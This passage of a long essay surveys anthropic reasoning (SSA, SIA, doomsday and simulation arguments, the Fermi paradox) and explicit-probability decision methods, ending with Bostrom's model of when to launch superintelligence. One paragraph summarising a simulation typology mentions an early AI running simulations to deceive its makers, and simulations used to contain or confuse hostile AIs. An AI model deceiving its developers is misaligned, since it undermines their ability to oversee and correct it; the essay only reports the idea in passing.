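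An even split between SSA and SIA can be calculated in two ways. If you apply each rule separately and average the results, you get 52%. If you instead average the two sets of starting odds and treat your birth rank as evidence about the rules as well as the totals, you get 96%. Someone who starts from SIA is almost sure of the larger total, so she expects a rank in the trillions. Someone who starts from SSA gives a rank of 100 billion about 48 times as much probability as she does. It is doubtful whether a birth rank can be evidence for a rule of reasoning, but anyone who splits her credence between the rules has to take a view on that.

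Using only two totals also affects the result under SSA. If we add a middle total of 2 trillion people with a prior of 20%, and cut the largest total's prior to 75%, SSA gives the smallest total 71% instead of 98%, and the middle one 28%. Under SIA, every total still keeps its prior.

### Simpson's version

In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) argues that SIA does not block the doomsday argument once you allow for people on other planets. He compares planets to urns and their inhabitants to balls, numbered within each urn by order of birth. Someone tips all the balls into one large urn and draws one, and you have to guess how many balls its original urn held.

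Suppose the universe contains 200 trillion people, divided into a thousand civilisations of 200 billion or gathered in a single civilisation. SIA makes no difference, because the number of observers is the same either way. But the first universe has a thousand people with a birth rank of 100 billion, while the second has only one. The thousandfold shift towards small civilisations therefore occurs whichever assumption you start from.

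Simpson uses a range of possible sizes instead of two, and finds a 1 in *k* chance that the number of people ever born in a civilisation exceeds *k* times your birth rank. Setting *k* to 2 gives an even chance that at most another 100 billion people will be born, which would take about 700 years at the present rate of about 140 million births a year. He puts the risk for this century at about 0.2% a year, or 13% by 2100.

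Simpson's result depends on fixing the number of observers first and then dividing them among civilisations. If you instead fix the number of civilisations at a thousand and ask how large each becomes, the universe with the larger civilisations has a thousand times as many people. SIA then favours that universe by the same factor, and the cancellation returns. His claim that the two assumptions agree therefore depends on a third assumption, about whether bigger civilisations would mean more people in total or fewer civilisations. His 0.2% also ignores actual dangers, so it would be the same for a planet with our population history and no nuclear weapons.

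### Reference classes

You can't apply SSA until you choose a reference class. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, a draft paper, Turchin tabulates the results for different classes using a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If you observe something at a random point in its existence, there is a 95% chance that its total lifespan will be less than 20 times its current age. This gives a limit of about 4 million years for *Homo sapiens*, which is 200,000 years old, and about 100,000 years for civilisation, which is 5,000 years old. For the class of people who know about the doomsday argument, which Turchin estimates has at least 10,000 members, the limit falls in the 24th century.

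*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025) jokingly applies the doomsday argument to mentions of the argument itself. The internet forum LessWrong had mentioned it 44 times in 16 years, so the mentions should stop around 2041. The arithmetic is no worse than in the serious cases. Turchin accepts that a class can end while its members survive, since people may simply lose interest in the doomsday argument.

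Simpson thinks the freedom to choose a reference class is harmless as long as nobody picks its boundary after the fact. He was born at about 56° north, and the number of Europeans, Britons or Scots born south of him is a reasonable guide to how many of the same group were born north of him. If he started counting at the Mediterranean because it was nearby, he would wrongly conclude that few people lived further north. For the same reason, he warns against counting only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons. There will always be some recent landmark, and we can't see the ones just ahead. Turchin's class of doomsday thinkers looks vulnerable to this objection.

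Another choice of reference class removes the doomsday shift altogether. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a half-joking forum post, points out that people ask such questions soon after the development of science, when they have no better way to answer them. Suppose nobody born after the first 200 billion people asks. Then both totals contain the same number of people who ask, your rank is equally probable on both, and SSA leaves you at 5%. So changing the reference class can move the answer as much as switching to SIA does.

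The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore distrusts SSA when its conclusion depends on choosing a narrow reference class. Mogensen is less troubled, because every inference from frequencies needs a reference class. An insurer, for example, has to decide whether to count you among drivers, young drivers or drivers of red cars. The insurer can check which grouping predicts claims, but nobody has a record of civilisations that have ended to check against.

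### The simulation argument

The second argument is that if future people run many detailed simulations of history, and the simulated people are conscious, then most people with experiences like ours may be simulated. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true: humanity is very likely to die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

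If there are *x* simulated histories for every real one, and all histories contain about the same number of people, then simulated people make up *x*/(*x* + 1) of the total. If you are certain that *x* is 1, your probability of being simulated should be 0.5. Now suppose you think there is a 10% chance that *x* is 10 and a 90% chance that it is 0. The expected value of *x* is still 1, but your probability of being simulated is 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.09. Putting the expected value of *x* into the fraction, instead of averaging the fraction over the possible values of *x*, would give 0.5, which is more than five times too high.

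This changes under SIA. In a hundred universes that match your credences, ten each contain one real history and ten simulated ones, and the other ninety each contain one real history. That makes 100 real histories and 100 simulated ones, so if you count every person equally, the answer is 0.5 again. Under SIA only the expected number of simulations per real history matters, so the disagreement becomes extreme when there is a small chance of a very large number. A 1% chance of 100,000 simulations per real history gives a probability of being simulated of about 1% without SIA and 99.9% with it.

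Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, uses a different argument to reach a high probability of being simulated. He starts with what you would believe about the number of simulations if you assumed that you were not in one. In his example, that assumption gives a 90% chance of no simulated people and a 10% chance of 100 for every real person. The expected ratio is 10, and he proves that the odds of being simulated are then at least 10 to 1. The proof's only principle about self-location is that if all you know about yourself is that you belong to a group in which simulated people outnumber real ones by *r* to 1, your odds of being simulated should be *r* to 1.

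The result depends on what the 10% means. If it is your credence before you assume anything about whether you are real, the same principle gives only about a 10% chance of being simulated, but if it is your credence on the assumption that you are real, the chance is at least 91%. Most people who estimate such a figure in prose would never think to ask which one they meant.

Thomas has a good reason for choosing the second reading. Our evidence about computing power comes from the world we see. If we are real, it bears on how many simulations our descendants could run, but if we are simulated, we may learn very little from it about the world that contains the computer. The second reading therefore helps Thomas avoid a standard objection to the simulation argument, that anyone who accepts its conclusion loses the evidence that led to it.

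He still faces a problem with reference classes. We seem to know that our universe is vast, ancient and mostly lifeless. Simulating all of that would be wasteful when a programmer could fake its appearance. If you restrict the class to people whose universe really is like that, it includes few simulated people, so the expected ratio falls. Leaving the class unrestricted ignores a fact that favours your being real. One of his tentative replies is that your evidence may consist only of appearances, which simulated people would share. *Are You a Sim?*, by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, had raised a related objection to Bostrom, arguing that when you have particular information about whether you have some property, you should base your credence on that information rather than on the proportion of people who have the property.

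Advocates also write the argument out in symbols. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (2025) concludes that, if willing civilisations would on average compute many worlds, your credence in at least one of three possibilities must be close to 1: doom, abstention, or our world having been computed. That doesn't follow if you average the fraction of worlds that are simulated over your uncertainty. If you give a third to each of Bostrom's three possibilities, your credence in being simulated is only about a third, which according to Thomas is roughly where Bostrom ends up. If you instead put the expected number of simulations into the fraction, you get nearly 1, and the notation looks just as exact.

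People can also easily misjudge which way new evidence points. Thomas argues that discovering a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds could be evidence that you are near the top of the hierarchy of simulations, or even in the real world. Several writers think the discovery should instead make you confident that you are simulated. Thomas disagrees because most simulated worlds would contain no simulations of their own. If people in the real world ran 100 simulations and each of those contained 100 more, 99% of all the worlds would contain none.

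Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) gives a probability of about 60% that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. Together these figures imply a 45% chance of thousands of conscious simulations. But by "large" he means at least tens of thousands of minds. A thousand simulations of that minimum size would hold some 10 million minds, a tiny number beside the 100 billion people born so far. The fraction in the simulation argument depends on how many simulated people have lives like ours, and a 45% chance of many simulations is compatible with almost any value of that fraction.

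### The Fermi paradox

The third argument starts from the absence of any sign of aliens. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so even if intelligent life is rare, it should have arisen around some of them, and some of the resulting civilisations should have had time to spread. Since we see none, something must usually prevent this, and it may still lie ahead of us.

The usual estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of stars with suitable planets and the share of those planets on which life begins. Ord, Sandberg and Eric Drexler objected to entering a single best guess for each fraction. Their toy example has nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The chance that a given star has a civilisation is therefore one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations.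 The chance of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

Now suppose you don't know the factors, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Each still averages 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But the chance of an empty galaxy is now about 21%. A few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny, and with nine factors that happens quite often. The high average comes from the cases where most factors are large and the galaxy is crowded.

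Sandberg, Drexler and Ord repeated the exercise with ranges meant to reflect actual scientific knowledge. They found a substantial chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and even in the observable universe, so the silence should not surprise us much. The paradox arises largely because people multiply best guesses without accounting for the uncertainty in each.

The most obvious objection to this result concerns the width of the ranges. If each factor in the toy example runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the best guesses don't change, but the chance of an empty galaxy falls from 21% to less than one in a thousand. The answer depends on how low the ranges go, which is a matter of judgement for a factor such as the origin of life, where scientists know of only one case. Sampling each factor separately also assumes that the factors are independent. If planets that are good for simple life tend to be good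 for complex life too, the distribution of the product will be different. The calculation has moved the dispute from whether aliens exist to how little we know about particular steps, which biologists and astronomers can investigate.

The toy example also leaves out anthropic reasoning. Under SIA, you give extra weight to versions of the galaxy with many civilisations because they contain more observers. With the wide ranges, this lowers the chance that we are alone from 21% to below 0.1%, before you account for telescopes having found no other civilisations.

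SIA also has a grim consequence once you consider that we see no other civilisations. Turchin describes an argument by the researcher Katja Grace that compares two explanations. Either life is so rare that the observable universe contains one civilisation, or it contains millions, all of which destroy themselves before they spread. If you start with even odds, SIA leads you to favour the second explanation by a million to one or more. SIA cancels the doomsday argument but thus supports another argument with much the same conclusion. Grace's argument is weaker if the danger ahead has nothing to do with how common life is. Conversely, Saad notes that the absence of other civilisations would count against principles such as SIA that lead you to expect many.

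Simpson denies that the silence is evidence of anything. If alien machines had taken over the Earth's resources long ago, no native species would have evolved to notice, so every species finds its own planet untouched. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expects no more than about 100 technological civilisations in the galaxy, with the nearest some 3,000 light years away and hard to detect. He therefore thinks silence is about equally probable whether civilisations are common or rare, so it should not change the odds. The three positions differ in the likelihood ratio they assign to the silence.

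### Turchin's attempts to map the field

Turchin tried to organise these debates in a large diagram of the doomsday argument, with rules such as SSA and SIA along one axis and different ways of running the argument along the other. Rebuttals and possible escapes appear at the side. The diagram helps readers see which objection applies to which version, but it assigns no probabilities.

*A Meta-Doomsday Argument* estimates the probability that some version of the Doomsday argument is valid, using published opinion as a stand-in for a prediction market. It lists eight researchers who support the argument and eleven who oppose it, which gives 0.42. It then weights them by h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a person's work. The supporters average 23.5 and the paper puts the opponents' average at 7.9, which gives 0.74. Since six of the eight supporters defend a strong version,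 the paper assigns a probability of about 0.49 to extinction within the next few centuries.

The draft warns that it may contain errors, and two affect its result. The opponents' scores add up to 158, which Turchin divides by 20, though there are only 11 of them. The correct average is 14.4, which lowers 0.74 to 0.62. He also gives strong versions two-thirds of the total, though six out of eight is three-quarters. The two mistakes nearly cancel, and the corrected figure is 0.47.

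The larger faults are harder to fix. Turchin counts Bostrom among the eight supporters but describes him as uncertain. The list may not represent informed opinion, because researchers write papers on the doomsday argument when they have something to say about it. A physicist's h-index mostly reflects his work in physics, so citation counts aren't evidence about anthropic reasoning. Turchin also treats the strong version's validity as if it made early extinction certain, although Simpson, another supporter on the list, calculates a 13% chance of extinction by 2100. Writing the numbers down has made the calculation easy to criticise.

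*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin et al., 2019) classifies simulations by purpose, size, cost and creator, and asks which type we are most likely in. It assumes that the probability of being in each type is proportional to the number of times that type is run. An early AI might run tens to thousands of simulations to deceive its makers, or its makers might run that many to contain it. A later AI might run trillions of simulations of the period when the first powerful AI appears, partly to make hostile AIs unsure whether they are in the real world. A simulation meant to resurrect the dead might need to run only once.

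With numbers like these, a single guess determines the result. If "trillions" is too high by a factor of a million, that type still equals or outnumbers the simulations that run a thousand times. By the same rule, the resurrection type should be negligible, yet Turchin and colleagues place it among the most probable. They could defend this by supposing that its creators deliberately run many copies, a possibility they discuss elsewhere in the paper. The classification matters because it bears on how long a simulation would last, and they conclude that all the most probable types except resurrection are at risk of termination within hundreds of years or less, since a creator has little reason to keep running a simulation that has served its purpose.

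They also consider counting by energy instead of by number of runs, because one could split a computer mind into two that each use half the power. If a simulated mind used a millionth of the energy of a human brain, a billion simulations would outweigh one real world by only a thousand to one. This is another disagreement about how to count observers, and the classification doesn't resolve it.

### How people choose between the rules

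People choose between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) by imagining cases and asking which consequences they can accept. Most of that reasoning is informal, and a probability map does not determine which assumption to use.

The best-known case against SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", which Mogensen retells. In it, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, and the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. Most people feel she can't know this by reasoning alone. Some defenders of SIA accept her conclusion.

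Some cases are a problem for SSA too. Mogensen observes that the doomsday argument persuades very few people, and one can treat that reluctance as evidence against the assumption behind it. Commenters on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* test the assumption with a shop where you take ticket number 20 and wonder whether the shop will close soon. In a town where half the shops never close and half shut at five, a low number is good evidence that you are in one that shuts. If you know nothing about how long shops stay open, many people no longer feel that the ticket is much evidence. The case suggests that sampling arguments get their force from a known population, which we don't have for civilisations.

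The post *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* makes a more general case for SIA. It recommends updating on your existence as on any other fact, as long as you know which observer you are and there is only one of you, and this gives the same answers as SIA. This applies to the doomsday argument and the Great Filter. The post makes no such claim for cases with exact copies, such as some simulations.

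Informal argument can also show that a case proves less than it seemed to. The presumptuous philosopher can't use her birth rank to cancel her trillion-to-one odds, because she doesn't know it. But the philosopher Bradley Monton pointed out that she could instead use any fact that is true of the same number of observers on both theories, such as occupying a particular place at a particular moment. She knows "I am here now", and exactly one person is here now on either theory. If that counts as evidence, the odds return to even.

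Mogensen then asks whether this revives the doomsday argument. If knowing where you are has already cancelled the effect of SIA, learning your birth rank would seem to raise your credence in extinction. He answers that it doesn't, because your location already implies that you were born before anyone who would exist only if the total population were larger. Learning your exact rank adds nothing, so he rejects the original doomsday argument.

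Mogensen does not think your location implies how *important* you are. Suppose we live in a "time of perils" when humanity can destroy itself or secure its future, that 10 billion people live through it, and that no later generation will have as much influence. A randomly chosen person is a thousand times more likely to be one of those 10 billion if humanity soon dies out than if it survives, so by the same arithmetic as before, a 5% prior that it soon dies out rises to 98%. Mogensen argues that using SIA to cancel this increase would be double counting, because SIA has already been used to cancel the earlier one. One way to avoid the conclusion is to become much less confident that you can affect the long-run future. He leans towards that but says he doesn't know.

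Counting people raises a doubt about Mogensen's last step. Each hypothesis contains the same 10 billion people in the time of perils, and one person in exactly your position. If you weight each hypothesis by its total number of people, as SIA requires, and then exclude everyone who doesn't fit what you know about yourself, the odds return to 5 to 95, however many facts you use. Mogensen gets an extra shift because he treats "I am here now" as separate evidence, while holding that it doesn't tell you where in history "here" is. Counting people can't show that he is wrong to do this, but it does show that this is the step a critic has to dispute.

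### What accuracy could mean

Ordinary cases provide some evidence that sampling arguments work. Turchin was born on the 246th day of the year, and doubling that gives an estimate of 492 days for the year's length, about a third too long but of the right order of magnitude. At 44, he applied the same rule to his age and got 88, a typical lifespan. Gott used it with some success to predict how long Broadway shows would run. None of these tests can distinguish SSA from SIA, though. The two assumptions give different answers only when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, and the number of people doesn't depend on the length of the year or the run of a show.

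The Sleeping Beauty problem is a simple case of that kind. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first awakening. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? In 1,000 repetitions there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. If you add up the Brier penalties over all awakenings, she does best by answering one third, which matches SIA. If you first average the penalties within each experiment, she does best by answering one half, which matches SSA.

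The doomsday argument has the same structure. Imagine 100 separate human histories, five with 200 billion people and 95 with 200 trillion, and ask each of the first 200 billion people in every history for the probability that theirs is a short one. If every person's forecast counts equally, the best answer is 5%, because 5% of the people you ask are in short histories. If you instead average the penalties within each history and give all 100 histories equal weight, the best answer is 98%. The early people are the whole population of a short history but only one person in a thousand in a long one, where everyone else can tell from their birth rank that the history is long and so incurs no penalty. A mistake by the early people therefore hardly affects a long history's average.

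SSA and SIA each give perfectly calibrated forecasts under one way of scoring them. In the simulation example, the best forecast is likewise 50% if you count people and 9% if you count universes. Even if someone could collect a complete track record from many civilisations, it wouldn't settle the matter, because two people could score it differently and disagree about which forecasters had done better.

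## How explicit probabilities change decisions

People have to act on many probabilities that nobody can check against outcomes. A government deciding whether to regulate AI can't wait for data on how other civilisations fared with it, and doing nothing is also a decision. A probability map could therefore be worth drawing because it improves choices, even if nobody can check its accuracy.

### Expected value and thresholds

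When people measure outcomes in money or lives instead of utility, they call the probability-weighted total the *expected value*. Suppose a safety measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. Without the measure you expect to lose *p* × *L*, so the measure is worth paying for if:

*p* > *C* / *L*

The right-hand side is a threshold, and the decision depends only on whether *p* is above it. If the measure costs $1 billion and the loss would be $1 trillion, the threshold is 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 30% should both pay, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. But few measures remove a risk completely. If this one removes only a tenth of it, the threshold rises to 1%, and only the second person should pay.

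In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that in public debate, the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts accept some wrongful acquittals because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests that a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk is the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million.

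By that standard, the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% and the worried people's 25% are both too high, since even 0.1% is 10,000 times the limit. Price accepts that nobody has accident statistics for advanced AI. But there were no large statistical trials for the shuttle either, and he points out that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. When the limit is this low, a rough judgement is enough to show that a risk deserves attention.

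Deciding whether to act requires more than the probability of catastrophe. That probability has to be compared with a threshold, *C*/*L*, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Funding more research costs little, so its threshold is low. Halting AI development could have a much higher threshold, because its costs could include the lives that AI-assisted medicine might have saved. The risk people accept also depends on the alternative. A passenger would refuse a flight with a 2% chance of crashing, but a patient with a failing heart might gladly accept an operation with a 2% chance of killing him.

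### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless you give him five dollars. You are almost certain he is lying, but however small a probability you give his threat, he can name a number of victims so large that paying him has the higher expected value. The case suggests that if people take expected values at face value, tiny probabilities of vast stakes will determine all their choices.

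Price calls this a reasonable point, but answers that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are not tiny. That is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but less good for an individual donor or voter. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the chance that one person's donation prevents it may be one in a billion, so the case for donating still depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast stake.

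In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell gave a mathematical argument for combining any rough estimate of the good a charity does per dollar with a *prior*, which is what you believed before you saw the estimate. He was responding to people who skip this step and give to whichever charity has the highest estimate.

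Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate built this preference into its scores by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Karnofsky's general formula assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve. Call the prior's mean *m* and its standard deviation *s*, and call the estimate *x* and the standard deviation of its error *e*. What you should then expect is:

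(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The formula is a weighted average that gives less weight to more uncertain figures. Suppose donations typically do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a particular donation would do 100 units.

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Weight on the estimate | What you should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5 |
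| 10 | 1% | 1.98 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 1.04 |

The estimate in the bottom row should barely change your mind, even though it is two standard deviations above zero, which many scientists would accept as evidence of a real effect.

In the mugger's case, suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and he claims that paying him is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. The formula gives an adjusted value of *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of a million about a millionth, so larger threats should carry less weight. Someone who instead says there is a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless, and multiplies by what remains, would value the claim of a million at 100 and pay. Karnofsky argues that such discounts look cautious but can be far too small. He made the same criticism of "Probing the Improbable", in which Ord and colleagues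 corrected a safety report by assigning a probability that it was flawed.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, as his own organisation did informally, but he thought a bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. The shape greatly affects the result. On a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a donation worth 100 is practically impossible, so only extremely precise evidence could convince you that you had found one. An estimate of 100 should lead you to expect about 1.04 if its error is 50, and 1.98 if its error is 10. If instead 99% of donations are worth 1 and 1% are worth 100, the same estimates should lead you to expect about 7.6 and almost exactly 100. Karnofsky answered that most of his arguments don't depend on the bell curve. That seems right for the general advice to trust rough estimates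 less, but the claim that a bigger threat deserves less attention does depend on it.

The formula also needs a defensible prior. BeerAdvocate knew the average rating of all its beers, but its choice of ten imaginary reviews was still a judgement call. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched. Nobody knows the average value of a charitable donation, let alone of an attempt to make AI safer. Karnofsky conceded that he couldn't usefully state his own prior, and that trusting his intuition might be an excuse for believing what he wanted to. He still preferred an openly stated intuition to a formula that left out most of what he knew.

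*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains another reason to distrust the option at the top of a list. If you always choose the option with the highest estimate, it will usually turn out worse than you estimated, even if your estimates are right on average. For example, suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and you estimate each with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking one will appear to be worth about 1.5. When some estimates are much rougher than others, the options with the roughest estimates, which are the speculative ones, are the most likely to rank first.

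### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), Karnofsky later described two styles of decision-making. In *sequence thinking*, you build one model of the decision, enter your best guess for each question and accept the result. In *cluster thinking*, you consider the decision from several perspectives and weigh their conclusions by how much you trust each perspective. You also cap the influence of any perspective you don't much trust, however large its claims. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

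He illustrates this with a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that researches ways to improve the odds of colonising space. The sequence thinker halves her estimate for vaccination twice, to allow for weak evidence and incompetence. She cuts her estimate for space research successively by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for similar reasons and because experts and past experience favour charities like the first. This leaves vaccination with a quarter of its original estimate and space research with one part in 8,000. She still chooses space research if her original estimate for it was more than 2,000 times her estimate for vaccination, which it could easily be if it included the whole future of humanity. The cluster thinker counts the same calculation as a weak point in favour of space research. She weighs it against the vaccination charity's better management, the experts' opinion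 and the record of similar charities, and chooses vaccination.

Both of these people calculate, so the contrast between them differs from the one between probability maps and informal argument. A cluster thinker can draw a detailed map and treat its total as one consideration among several, but she won't let the total alone decide the matter when she has little confidence in the map.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for thinking that cluster thinkers make better decisions. A single wrong estimate can invalidate a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson based his case for cryonics on ten propositions, giving each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the right figure for just one of them was 1 in 100,000, his case failed. Successful forecasting systems also tend to combine several models and to limit the influence of any model whose output differs wildly from the others. Karnofsky also imagines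 a drunk man who has thought of a brilliant argument for jumping from a height. The man needs a fixed limit on what he will do on the strength of any argument, because he would use the same impaired judgement to decide how much to discount this one.

But Karnofsky also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions to criticism, leads people to ideas that convention would rule out, and helps them understand a subject in depth. Limiting the weight of an unfamiliar argument can lead someone to dismiss an important idea. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including other people's views on the most worrying global catastrophes. He had taken them for naive chains of logic, then found that far more research was behind them than he had realised.

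In a reply to the post, Robert Wiblin gave an example of a scoring scale that is too limited. People who believe that the solar system is all there is give a space charity the maximum score for potential impact, 5 out of 5, but it loses to a rival on other criteria. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The charity's score can't rise, so it still loses. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures occur when the most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed and said that a perfectly rational person might react to the discovery this way.

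Nick Beckstead worried that a few trivial points about rudeness and company policy could together outweigh an uncertain argument about a nuclear meltdown. Carl Shulman thought the enormous gaps between causes often came from uneven comparisons, such as counting the effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. If he is right, correcting the comparison would be better than capping the result.

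Beckstead also found a problem with the formal version of cluster thinking that Karnofsky published alongside the post. Suppose an act is worth 1,000, give or take 10, under one model and 10,000, give or take 100, under another. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. Beckstead would instead weight each estimate by the probability that its model is right, which gives 5,500 if the models are equally likely. Weighting by precision suits noisy measurements of the same thing, but weighting by probability makes more sense when theories conflict, and it lets a large claim count in proportion to its size. Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is between conflicting theories, so the formula doesn't justify capping the influence of large claims there. The case for a cap has to rest on people's tendency to misjudge the probabilities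 of theories they hardly understand.

### Giving probabilities to decision theories

The choice between capping claims and multiplying them out has its most surprising consequences when someone is uncertain about decision theory itself. She may be unsure whether to weigh what her act causes, as in causal decision theory, or what it is evidence for, as in evidential decision theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that she should take both theories into account, and that the stakes under each can matter more than which she finds more credible.

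In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. Box A always holds one dose, and box B holds ten if the predictor foresaw that you would take only B, and none otherwise. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes saves one more life. By evidential reasoning, taking only B saves about nine more. If you have 99% credence in the causal theory and 1% in the evidential one, and weight the stakes by these credences, the case for taking both boxes is worth 0.99 expected lives and the case for taking only B about 0.09.

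MacAskill and colleagues then point out that the universe is probably very big and may contain many people much like you who face similar choices. You have no effect on them, so the causal stakes are still one life. But your choice is evidence about theirs, and an altruist cares about the people they could save, so the evidential stakes grow. If they grow by a factor of 10,000, taking only box B wins by 900 to 0.99, though a factor of 12 would be enough for it to win. They conclude that an altruist who is unsure between the theories should typically act on the evidential one, even if she thinks the causal one is much more likely to be right.

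The argument relies on hedging between theories, which MacAskill and colleagues defend with further cases. In one, box A is certainly empty, and box B holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take B alone. Leaving box A loses you nothing under the causal theory, while taking it loses you a great deal under the evidential theory. Even someone with 90% credence in the causal theory should surely leave it. In another case, you can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct. With up to ten lives at stake, it would be reckless not to buy the book, yet if you followed either theory alone, you would save the $5 and act on that theory straight away. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the evidential stakes were higher.

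Part of the wager looks like a discovery about rational choice rather than an artefact of multiplying credences by stakes. Similar people elsewhere raise the stakes on one theory and leave them unchanged on the other, and you can see this without any numbers. The empty box also makes it hard to deny that some hedging is reasonable.

To get from some hedging to a win for the evidential theory by 900 to 0.99, you also have to decide how much evidential value equals one unit of causal value, and neither theory includes an exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues propose one, but nobody has to accept it. If you instead give each theory votes in proportion to your credence, the causal theory wins by 99 to 1. The size of the universe may not help the evidential theory either, because the extra stakes would cancel out if as many people tended to choose the opposite of what you choose as tended to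 choose the same. Multiplying credences by stakes without a cap also invites another mugging, since someone could describe a third theory that you give one chance in a million but whose stakes are a trillion times higher again. The large numbers in the wager mostly come from the rule for combining theories, and the case for that rule rests on intuitions about empty boxes and five-dollar books.

### Bostrom's surgery and Yudkowsky's asteroid

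Bostrom (2026) presents a formal model of AI risk in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which drew a reply that year in the form of a parable. The model addresses when people should launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. Other writers had compared building such AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day from ageing, disease and other causes.

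His simplest model has three inputs. Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching now raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

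This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%, the point at which average life expectancy breaks even. If medicine added only 20 years, the break-even point would be 33%. Breaking even is far from enough to show that such a risk would be acceptable. At a risk of 96%, life expectancy is 56 years, but only because a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years outweighs a 96% chance that everyone dies at once.

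A second model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, and that each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk from AI by a tenth. If the risk starts at 50%, a year's delay lowers it to 45% and raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. This relative improvement of 10% outweighs the 2.5% chance of dying first, so it is better to wait. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%, which equals the chance of dying that year. The best delay is therefore about nine years. If the risk starts below 20%, it is best to launch immediately.

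Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because further waiting soon becomes unnecessary, and when it is very slow, because waiting is nearly useless. The best date is later if people care less about years further in the future, and earlier if life after the launch would be twice as good.

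These results, including the threshold for acceptable risk, depend heavily on whose interests count, and no forecast can settle whose should. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside anthropic reasoning, simulations and unusual decision theories. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same deployment decision, concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should be willing to accept more.

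Yudkowsky responded on the social network X with a mocking parable called "Asteroid of Immortality". In it, an asteroid heading for Earth stands for advanced AI, and people who hope it will give them eternal life reason like members of a cult.

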